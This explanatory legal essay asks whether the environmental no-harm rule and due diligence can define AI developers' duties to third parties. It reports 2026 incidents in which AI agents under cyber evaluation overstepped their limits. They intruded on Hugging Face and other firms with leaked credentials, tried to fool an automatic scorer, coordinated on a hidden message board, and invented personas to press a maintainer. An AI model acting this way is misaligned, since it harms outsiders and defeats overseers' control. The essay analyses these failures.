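# Duties of AI developers, and of the states that host them, to prevent harm to third parties

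## The question, and the incidents of 2026 that raised it

The duties of AI developers to third parties are the care they owe to outsiders whom their AI systems might harm. A developer is the company that trains an AI model and runs it during training and testing. A third party is a person or organisation harmed by an AI system without being its developer, its user or a party to a contract about it. The subject stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a British government institute each disclosed that models under test had targeted real computer systems whose owners had no part in the tests.

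The question is whether two ideas from environmental law offer a usable model for what AI developers owe each other, and for what the states that host them owe each other. Under the no-harm rule, a state must prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. Due diligence is the standard of care for judging whether the state made enough of an effort. Both ideas came out of work on a similar problem, in which fumes from a smelter on one side of a border damage farms on the other. Environmental lawyers have worked on that problem since the first half of the twentieth century. Any answer for AI has to fit the incidents of 2026, and the facts that matter most for duty are who knew what, on which day, and whom they told.

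### OpenAI and Hugging Face

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers often switch off some safeguards for it, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that use software tools to work through many steps on their own) have to find and exploit weaknesses in programs. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no open route to the internet. The incident that followed involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype drove most of the incident.

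The problems began in training, two months before the intrusion, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 8 May an agent was given a spreadsheet task that it could not finish without internet access, which it lacked. It tried to get access by breaking through an internal software service, but failed. Over the next weeks other agents began leaving notes for one another in the same service, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, along with the disallowed internet access.

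Hugging Face is an American company that hosts a very large public collection of AI models and datasets. The first use of an outsider's credentials came on 13 May, some eight weeks before the July intrusion, when an agent looking for a file tried the site with a Hugging Face user's access token that was exposed online. On 26 May, other agents used six such tokens to set up a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that ties the activity of 26 May to the July intrusion.

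On 27 June a security monitor alerted OpenAI to suspicious traffic inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued. Late on 4 July the agents' activity brought down the internal service. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

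According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day as the technical report, the leaders of the 5 July response were not aware of the message board or what it meant. Yet at least two groups of employees had seen the board by then: the internal team in late May and the responders of 27 June. Courts have long had to consider whether a company knows what any one of its teams knows, and the question matters a great deal here.

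Within a day of the restart, the agents were back on the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them where the other agents could read them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the episode, identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI and Hugging Face first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The intrusion did not help them, because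 the scorer OpenAI was using did not run the check they were trying to evade.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had got into part of the company's production infrastructure, that the company did not know which model was responsible, and that it had gone to law enforcement. Security workers use the word attribution for identifying who carried out an intrusion; international lawyers use it for something else, explained below. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, which had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's systems. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them, and the two companies worked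 out that they were looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a full week after the break-in ended. ExploitGym runs had continued until OpenAI began shutting them down in response to the alert of 19 July.

The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems but accessed little customer data. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and proposed a code change in it, which never reached production. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of a later timeline from Hugging Face, which covers some 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The timeline lists five datasets, all apparently connected with the test, as the only customer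 content the agents accessed. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. It still had to bear the cost of rebuilding servers, replacing credentials and bringing in outside forensic specialists.

The incidents also affected other third parties. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI also reported "a few accounts" in other evaluations. On Modal, a cloud computing company, the agents took over a customer's application and used it to attack Hugging Face, although Modal said its own platform had not been compromised. OpenAI said it was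 notifying the owners of the services.

On 26 August OpenAI published two accounts that differ on how avoidable this was. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have", which is close to an admission and is the wording a claimant's lawyer would probably quote. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

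OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was using this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One agent had written in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope".

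Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced part of a New York Times report of 29 September. According to the report, two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, and executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times had seen messages, so the claim is more than rumour, but the employees are anonymous. The outside review by METR (2026) does not settle the matter, because it concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own investigation process. The public therefore has only the company's and the newspaper's accounts of what OpenAI knew before 7 July.

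Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But he also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Anthropic's four incidents

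OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July but at first reached only two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The earliest intrusion dated from April, and for about three months neither Anthropic nor, as far as anyone knows, the victims were aware of it.

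Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had live internet access, although Claude's instructions stated that it had none. Claude therefore did not need a clever escape to reach the internet.

In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, and Claude used its credentials to gain further access. In the third, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke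 into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that included a fourth case. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems. The July search had missed this, and staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as bad. By then the company had notified all the affected parties. The assessment also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which made the harm worse than earlier accounts had indicated.

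Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because Claude had kept stating that everything it met was simulated. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now found two faults in the models themselves. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before and had described them in the documents it publishes with new models. This matters to the question of duty because a company that has documented a tendency will find it harder to argue that it did not expect it, though it can fairly reply that nothing so severe had happened before.

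Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. It has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that the sandbox is sealed, to state in the instructions what is off limits, and to watch the runs as they happen. Anthropic could therefore set terms for its evaluators, but it had not set these before.

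### The UK AI Security Institute

The third case differs in that a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran the test. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). On 4 August it reported that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models and catalogued 19 such actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

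In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer, a real person, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances and that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. This had been common practice, and the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A general security monitor picked up odd traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the team stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had dealt with. It also contacted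 other affected parties.

In all three organisations' accounts, the agents went furthest when their task had no permitted solution, or seemed to have none. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the intrusion. Claude turned to outside systems after failing to reach its intended target. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, though it also misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions. OpenAI had seen a smaller case of the same pattern on 8 May.

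### The legal terms

If one of the injured organisations wants redress, it would ordinarily bring a civil liability claim in a domestic court, usually for money, against whoever caused the loss. In a negligence claim, it must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay however careful it was. Both kinds of claim are disputes between private parties, and no government has to get involved.

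Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers to another state when it breaks an international obligation through conduct that counts as its own. Lawyers call that last condition attribution, which is the second sense of the word. The responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make good the injury. A company normally has no standing in such a dispute. It can ask its own government to take up the complaint, but the government can decline.

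Some international obligations come from treaties, which bind the states that join them. Others come from customary international law. A customary rule exists where states generally act in a certain way because they accept that the law requires it. To prove one, lawyers collect evidence of what governments have done, what they have said about it, and how courts have interpreted both. The no-harm rule is customary, so it binds even states that never signed anything on the subject. That is a large part of its appeal for AI, since no one would have to wait for an AI treaty. But the rule is vague, because no one drafted it with software in mind.

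A hosting state is a state with jurisdiction or control over a developer or over the computers that run its models. An American company that runs its models in a Norwegian data centre therefore has two hosting states, and Norway may know very little about what is happening on the servers.

Hugging Face is clearly a third party. It was also OpenAI's supplier, as the enquiry of 17 July shows, but that contract covered data hosting, not model testing. The Modal customer and the project maintainer in the British case are also third parties. Irregular is not, because it had an agreement with Anthropic about the tests that went wrong, and the two can settle their disputes under that agreement.

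### Binding law or a pattern to copy

People can bring environmental law into this question in two quite different ways, and they can switch between them without noticing.

One answer is that the law already applies. The no-harm rule binds states now, and if it covers damage done through computers, a state that hosts a developer must already make adequate efforts to stop that developer's models from harming other states. Whether this is correct depends on evidence of what states do and accept. The harm must also cross a border. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, described the incident as an American model hacking into an American company. On those facts, the United States owed Hugging Face nothing under the no-harm rule, because the rule protects other states, and neither did OpenAI, because the rule does not bind companies.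 This might change if some of the servers or injured users were abroad. OpenAI's timeline places the Hugging Face machines in four regions but does not name any country.

Such incidents can easily involve more than one state. Schneier asked his readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model, and thought it "would be an international crisis". The hosting state would be the only difference. Anthropic's July account doesn't name the three organisations or their countries, so some of them may well have been foreign. In the British case, part of the government was running the agents itself, whereas the no-harm rule mostly concerns private activity that a state has failed to restrain. If the maintainer lives outside Britain, a lawyer might not need that rule to connect the United Kingdom with what happened.

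The other way is to treat environmental law as a template. Someone who argues this way makes no claim about what the law requires today. A legislature could copy the rules between neighbouring states into a statute, developers could write them into an agreement among themselves, or a court could consult them when deciding what reasonable care means. The template would not depend on borders, so it could cover two companies in the same city.

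The objections depend on how the no-harm rule is used. The argument about what states owe each other fails if states have never accepted that the rule covers software, but the argument about companies does not depend on that acceptance. Other objections apply only to the argument about companies, because companies can go bankrupt, compete for the same customers, and have courts and legislatures above them, which states mostly do not.

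On the facts as they stand, only the template could help Hugging Face. Under it, OpenAI would be treated like a state whose plant has begun to leak and Hugging Face like the neighbouring state, and the question would be when OpenAI should have warned Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were using Hugging Face users' credentials by 13 May. OpenAI warned the maker of the faulty software on 6 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July.

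## The no-harm rule between neighbouring states

In its modern form, the no-harm rule requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control, including private and lawful ones. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, meaning a duty to make adequate efforts. Under an obligation of result, the state would be in breach whenever the harm happened, however hard it had tried to prevent it. No single treaty sets out the rule for all activities. Lawyers developed it over some sixty years from an arbitration about a smelter, a case about naval mines, two conference declarations and an opinion on nuclear weapons, and these sources are not entirely consistent.

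### Trail Smelter

The smelter stood at Trail, British Columbia, in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles from the American border. It processed lead and zinc ores, releasing sulphur dioxide that drifted down the valley to the farms and forests of Washington State. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, which had owned the smelter since 1906, built two 409-foot chimneys in 1925 and 1927 and increased production. Emissions rose from about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. The arbitrators recount this history in their two awards, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941).

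A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, found that its fumes were doing damage, and paid a number of farmers. The dispute stayed private for about two years. Then the farmers formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the settlements stopped. By then the American government had taken up the complaint. In 1931 a joint commission of the two countries assessed the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000 and recommended that the company build plants to turn the sulphur into acid. Emissions fell by two thirds, partly because of the Depression, then doubled by 1935. Under a treaty of that year, Canada paid the $350,000 and the two governments referred the remaining questions to an American, a Canadian and a Belgian arbitrator.

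In their first award, on 16 April 1938, the arbitrators gave the United States $78,000 for damage to land and timber between January 1932 and October 1937. They refused the claims for livestock and town property for lack of proof, and the claim for local businesses' lost trade as too remote. They also refused to award the American government the cost of its investigations, explaining in 1941 that repairing damage is different from finding out its cause and extent. Hugging Face had both kinds of cost in 2026, when it rebuilt servers and hired forensic specialists. It could reply that the arbitrators were interpreting one treaty and dealing with a government's costs of preparing its case. Still, the distinction is awkward for victims of an intrusion, who may spend a great deal just working out what happened.

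In 1938 the arbitrators did not know enough about how the gas travelled to set permanent limits, so they ordered a trial period. Scientists studied the valley with balloons and aircraft. They found that in the growing season, gas could gather high above the valley in the calm early morning. It could then come down when the sun warmed the ground, reaching every recorder almost at once. The gas was already on the crops by the time an instrument registered it, so the smelter had to cut its emissions before sunrise.

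The second award, of 11 March 1941, found no proof of damage after October 1937 and gave no more money, but it contains the passage that made the case famous. The tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or to let others use it, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in ordinary civil claims. The tribunal took it from a dispute between New York and New Jersey, in which the US Supreme Court had required much stronger proof from a state suing another state than from a private claimant. The tribunal also held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran the plant.

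The Trail Smelter arbitration is a fairly weak basis for a worldwide rule, because it involved only two friendly governments and is little evidence of what all states accepted in 1941. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution, so they relied on American cases between states of the US, and the treaty required them to apply American law alongside international law. Canada did not dispute the general principle and had already agreed to pay.

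The operating regime may be more useful as a model than the famous passage. The tribunal set hourly limits on sulphur, from eleven tons down to zero, that varied with season, time of day, wind and turbulence. The limit was zero when the air was still and the wind unfavourable. Automatic recorders measured sulphur dioxide along the valley. If the recorder at Columbia Gardens, six miles below the smelter, showed 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour. If turbulence was also bad, it had to shut down. The restriction lasted until readings had stayed at or below 0.2 for an hour. Both governments received monthly summaries and could send inspectors, and after 1942 either could ask a panel of scientists to change the limits. The smelter also had to keep emissions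 below the limits when prudence required it.

OpenAI also had an alarm, but when it went off on 27 June 2026, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. The smelter operator at Trail had no such discretion, because the reading itself triggered the cut in emissions.

The dispute formally ended in January 1950, when the United States returned $8,828.19 in unused compensation, according to EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution*.

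### From fumes to a general rule

The next case concerned naval mines rather than pollution. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel off Corfu that the Royal Navy had previously swept and found clear. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain told the International Court of Justice that 44 people had died and 42 had been injured, and claimed £875,000. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but could not prove it, and the Court never established who laid them. The main question was whether Albania had known about them.

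The International Court of Justice held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knows what happens there, or shift the burden of proof. But a state with exclusive control also holds most of the evidence, so the Court allowed the victim to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided that they left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court had plenty of such evidence that Albania knew about the mines. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and had fired towards British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would have taken more than two hours, some 500 metres from the shore. The Court's naval experts had an unlit boat pass one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, and observers saw and heard it clearly. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines.

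The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5. According to a summary of the judgment by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, Albania should have warned the ships, partly because every state is obliged not to knowingly allow its territory to be used contrary to the rights of other states.

Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1972, recognises each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources. It also makes each state responsible for ensuring that activities within its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas such as the high seas that belong to no state. This wording omits the earlier qualifier "knowingly". Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats the text almost word for word, but adds that states may follow their own developmental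 policies as well as their environmental ones.

Neither declaration is binding, but both are evidence of what governments accept. In 1996 the International Court of Justice answered a question from the UN General Assembly about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In that opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court wrote in passing that every state has a general obligation to ensure that activities under its jurisdiction or control respect the environment of other states and of areas that no state controls. It called this obligation "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". The opinion was advisory and not binding, but Matheson (2025) points out in *The Environmental Effects of Nuclear Weapons and the 1996 World Court Opinion* that such opinions can carry considerable weight in how international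 law develops and whether states accept it. The Court has since repeated the point in judgments of 1997, 2010 and 2015, which Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) list in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, and it applied the rule to greenhouse gases in its 2025 climate opinion.

The environmental version of the rule is now almost certainly customary law. However, it protects only the environment, and a company's servers are not obviously part of that. The Corfu Channel formula protects the rights of other states in general, which suits a computer intrusion much better, but it applies only to a state that knew its territory was being used to violate those rights. Anyone applying the rule to AI would want the breadth of Corfu Channel without its knowledge requirement, and no court has yet combined the two versions in this way for software.

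### Why the 2001 articles leave out compensation

The International Law Commission, a body of experts that helps the General Assembly codify and develop international law, spent more than twenty years turning these materials into a text. Pemmaraju (2023), who became the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject in 1997, describes that work in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*.

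The Commission had been working since 1955 on state responsibility, which concerns wrongful acts. But a factory can operate lawfully and with due care and still do serious damage across a border, and the victim then has no claim under the law of wrongful acts. In 1978 the Commission therefore opened a separate topic, liability for the harmful consequences of acts that international law does not prohibit.

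The International Law Commission made steady progress on prevention but repeatedly stalled over who should pay for harm. Julio Barbosa, the rapporteur from 1985, at first wanted the state to be strictly liable. Opponents replied that the activities were lawful. He then proposed that the state should be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence, and that the operator should pay for the harm regardless of fault.

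Developing countries also objected that a state should not be accountable for risks from a plant on its territory that only a foreign company understood. They had in mind the Bhopal disaster, in which gas leaked from a chemical plant in India controlled by an American parent company. Barbosa's 1989 draft covered only states that knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that states knew unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries. Norway would have the same objection if an American developer ran dangerous tests in a Norwegian data centre.

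In 1992 the Commission separated prevention from compensation so that it could at least finish its work on prevention. It adopted the articles on prevention in 2001 and a set of principles on allocating losses in 2006. The split was partly logical, since precautions come before harm and payment comes after it, but the main reason seems to have been that governments could agree on prevention and not on compensation. As a result, the 2001 articles don't specify who pays when harm occurs even though everyone took care.

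The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) contains nineteen articles. The first two limit its scope to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm across borders through their "physical consequences", a phrase that is hard to apply to software. Article 3 sets out the central duty, which is to take all appropriate measures to prevent such harm or at least to minimise the risk of it. Most of the other articles set out procedures for meeting that duty. The state must require prior authorisation for the activity, have the risk assessed, notify states that may be harmed, consult them if they ask, and seek a fair balance between its interests and theirs. It may withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, an exception that AI developers would want to use. Later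 articles require contingency plans and prompt warning of an emergency, and the last one covers the settlement of disputes.

The General Assembly took note of the articles, but states have never turned them into a treaty (International Law Commission, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, 2015). The articles bind states only insofar as they reflect customary law, and some reflect it more clearly than others.

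### The reasoning behind the rule

The argument for the rule starts from each state's exclusive control over its own territory. Only Canada could license, inspect or close a smelter in British Columbia. The American government could measure the gas that crossed the border and complain about it, but it had no authority over the smelter.

States are also legal equals, so none can claim a freedom that it denies to its neighbour. Glickenhaus writes in *Potential ICJ Advisory Opinion* that one state's sovereignty ends where another's begins. This principle does not settle much by itself, because it supports both sides. Canada's sovereign right to smelt ore, for example, conflicts with the United States' sovereign right to clean air. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first rapporteur on the topic, admitted that no simple formula reconciles the two.

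The deciding reason for this duty is that the neighbour may not step in and deal with the danger at its source. In Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy went back into Albanian waters three weeks after the explosions and cleared the mines without permission. The Court held unanimously that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though the mines had killed British sailors and Albania had done nothing about them. Because only the state where the danger lies may remove it, the law can hardly allow that state to do nothing.

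This reasoning supports a duty to try to prevent harm rather than a guarantee that none will occur, because a state controls what happens on its territory but not the wind. The reasoning is weaker where control exists only on paper, as in the objection about Bhopal. Some of it applies to the events of July 2026. Only OpenAI could stop its evaluation runs, since Hugging Face had no right to enter OpenAI's network to do so. But unlike the farmers, who could do nothing about the air, Hugging Face could at least strengthen its own security.

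### Preventing harm and forbidding it

Despite its name, the no-harm rule is a duty to take care to prevent significant cross-border damage, not a ban on causing it. A state may therefore be in breach for carelessness before anything has gone wrong, but an accident does not put it in breach if it was careful.

Trail Smelter falls between an obligation of conduct and an obligation of result. The tribunal ordered the smelter to refrain from causing damage in Washington State and provided for an indemnity if damage occurred, even if the smelter had fully complied with the operating regime. That looks like an obligation of result. But the tribunal let the smelter keep operating, under a regime meant to prevent serious fumigations without unreasonably restricting output. It rejected an American proposal for fixed payments whenever pollution readings got too high, because that would hamper the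 smelter unnecessarily.

The arbitrators also discussed a Swiss case about a shooting range that endangered the neighbouring canton. The Swiss court first stopped the shooting, then allowed it again once the canton that ran the range had made improvements, although some danger remained. The court held that demanding the removal of all danger went too far, and that a range near a cantonal border needed no more precautions than one in the interior. The equivalent for a company would be to protect outsiders as carefully as it protects itself. OpenAI would have trouble meeting even that standard, because it was running its reasoning monitor on most of its internal coding agents but not on the evaluations that reached Hugging Face.

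### Looking back or looking ahead

Lawyers disagree about which of these ideas is central to the rule. Many treat cross-border harm as a kind of tort (a civil wrong), starting from an injury and working back to whoever caused it. On this view, Trail Smelter was a case of trespass or negligence between states. The International Law Commission's draft *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (1998) instead places prevention in the phase before significant harm has happened, which makes it closer to risk management.

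Sourgens (2025), in *Climate Prevention*, argues that the tort model does not work for climate change, for two reasons. The first, which he calls the "property line" problem, is that sulphur from the Trail smelter crossed a border and hurt people on the other side, whereas greenhouse gases harm everyone, including the emitter, wherever they end up. The second is the "water glass" problem. The last drop makes a glass overflow but is no more wrongful than the first, so if the first emissions were not wrongful, it is hard to say why today's are. He would base prevention on neighbourliness instead. States sharing a resource would each have a right to use it reasonably and duties to conserve it, act diligently, support development and pay a fair share of the costs.

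His criticism is persuasive for the climate, but it weakens the tort model much less for AI intrusions. OpenAI's agents crossed a clear boundary into one company's servers, and investigators could count the machines. The water glass would be more relevant to harm that builds up from many developers at once. If agents from a dozen companies pestered open-source maintainers with invented personas, as one agent did in the British tests, until the maintainers stopped trusting strangers, no single developer would have caused that loss of trust.

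Solar geoengineering raises the question of timing more sharply. It is meant to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles that aircraft spray into the upper atmosphere, but it could disrupt rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. There is no treaty on it and no one has deployed it at scale, so lawyers have to work out what the no-harm rule requires before any damage has occurred.

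Some argue that a state may not deploy a technology that is certain to cause significant harm abroad. Others would allow it with safeguards. The International Law Commission's 2021 guidelines on protecting the atmosphere are closer to this second view, and call for caution, openness and a prior assessment of the environmental impact. On the most permissive reading of the rule, a state may proceed as long as it makes reasonable efforts to limit the side effects and deals with the damage afterwards.

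The safeguards reading fits the 2001 articles best. They apply to lawful activities, which makes them a poor basis for a general ban, and their rules on authorisation and assessment would be pointless if states only had to remedy harm afterwards. The nuclear weapons opinion supports this reading, because the Court treated environmental damage as something states must take into account and did not outlaw the weapons because of it. The argument for a ban gets stronger as the harm becomes more certain, because a state that knows its project will injure its neighbours can hardly claim to be preventing the injury.

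Courts have mostly dealt with damage already done. The 2015 judgment comes closest to an exception. The Court found that Costa Rica had failed to assess the impact of a road beforehand, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Quentin-Baxter had thought that failing to take preventive steps should not by itself give other states a right of action, and Barbosa would have allowed a claim only if harm followed.

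The choice between the backward-looking and forward-looking views affects when a breach begins. If one treats OpenAI like a state, then on the backward-looking view it was in breach once agents were using outsiders' credentials or breaking into their systems. On the forward-looking view, it may already have been in breach on 7 July, when it resumed the evaluations without dealing with the message board, and that breach would not depend on any agent reaching Hugging Face.

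According to the literature on geoengineering, states could relax the no-harm rule among themselves by treaty, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it. So if the rule covers software, an AI agreement between the United States and China could not reduce either country's duties to Kenya or Brazil.

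## Which harms count, and whether damage done through computers is among them

States tolerate some harm from each other, and the no-harm rule applies only when the harm is significant. Lawyers disagree about whether damage done through computers counts. If it does not, the rule barely applies to AI, even if its reasoning fits AI well.

### How much harm is enough

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover harm to persons, property or the environment, so they go well beyond pollution. The harm must be significant, which the Commission (2001) defined in its commentary as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. It must have a real, objectively measurable effect on something like health, industry, property or agriculture in another state. The Commission thought that states should tolerate anything smaller, because even lawful activities in one state affect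 others.

The threshold of "significant" harm is lower than the "serious consequence" required in Trail Smelter. The Commission admitted that the word "significant" is ambiguous and that whether harm meets the threshold depends mostly on the facts of each case. It also expected what counts as significant to change over time, since people may come to value something they once thought unimportant, as they have with computer data.

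Because the duty begins before any harm occurs, the Commission also needed a threshold for risk, which it based on the probability of an accident combined with the size of the damage. The range runs from activities that will probably cause significant harm to activities that will probably cause none but could cause a disaster. The Commission left out activities with only a very low probability of significant harm, because otherwise the duty would apply to almost everything.

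It gave no formula, but multiplying probability by damage illustrates the idea. A 50% chance of $2 million in damage and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage both have an expected cost of $1 million. An AI evaluation with a leaky sandbox is closer to the first case, because an agent will quite likely get into an outsider's account. A test of a model that could conceivably disable a power grid is closer to the second. There the uncertainty itself becomes a legal problem, as a later section explains.

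The harm must occur in another state's territory or in another place under its jurisdiction, such as one of its ships. The two states need not share a border, so damage done over the internet to a server in a distant country counts as much as damage to a farm just across the border.

### Physical consequences

The International Law Commission limited the 2001 articles to physical consequences to keep the subject manageable. It wanted to exclude the harm that states do to each other through monetary and socio-economic policy. When a central bank raises interest rates, for instance, borrowers in other countries may suffer, but few governments would agree to consult those countries first.

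The Commission then made the limit stricter than this purpose required. The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality by a law of nature, without a policy decision in between. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons will blow up by accident, but not the risk that the state will use the weapons in a war.

Read literally, the limit to physical consequences excludes most of what happened in July 2026. The agents harmed Hugging Face by copying files and taking over accounts, not by physically damaging its servers. But the limit was meant to exclude harm from economic policy, and nobody was making economic policy here. An agent that escapes from a test is more like the accidental explosion than the decision to go to war, since no one at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. A customer who deliberately uses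 a model to rob a bank is closer to the state that goes to war. If the limit is read according to its purpose, the articles might therefore cover accidents in testing but not deliberate misuse, although on a literal reading they cover neither unless something physical follows.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply the no-harm rule to AI. They accept that the 2001 articles concern physical uses of territory, but argue that the customary rule behind the articles is wider. They point to cases where states or lawyers have treated non-physical losses as harm, including revenue lost through the drawing of a boundary, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating a population. They also cite a 1936 treaty against using radio broadcasts to incite war.

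These examples prove less than they seem to. Nuclear anxiety and relocation costs are non-physical losses, but they usually have a physical cause. A treaty about broadcasting binds only the states that joined it, and they may have joined because they thought the general rule was not enough. Coco and Dias also quote Quentin-Baxter, who wrote that no one had meant to confine the topic to ecology. But in the same sentence he described the topic as "activities involving the physical uses of territory", so his remark supports extending the rule beyond the environment but gives little support for extending it beyond physical activity.

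### The argument from Corfu Channel

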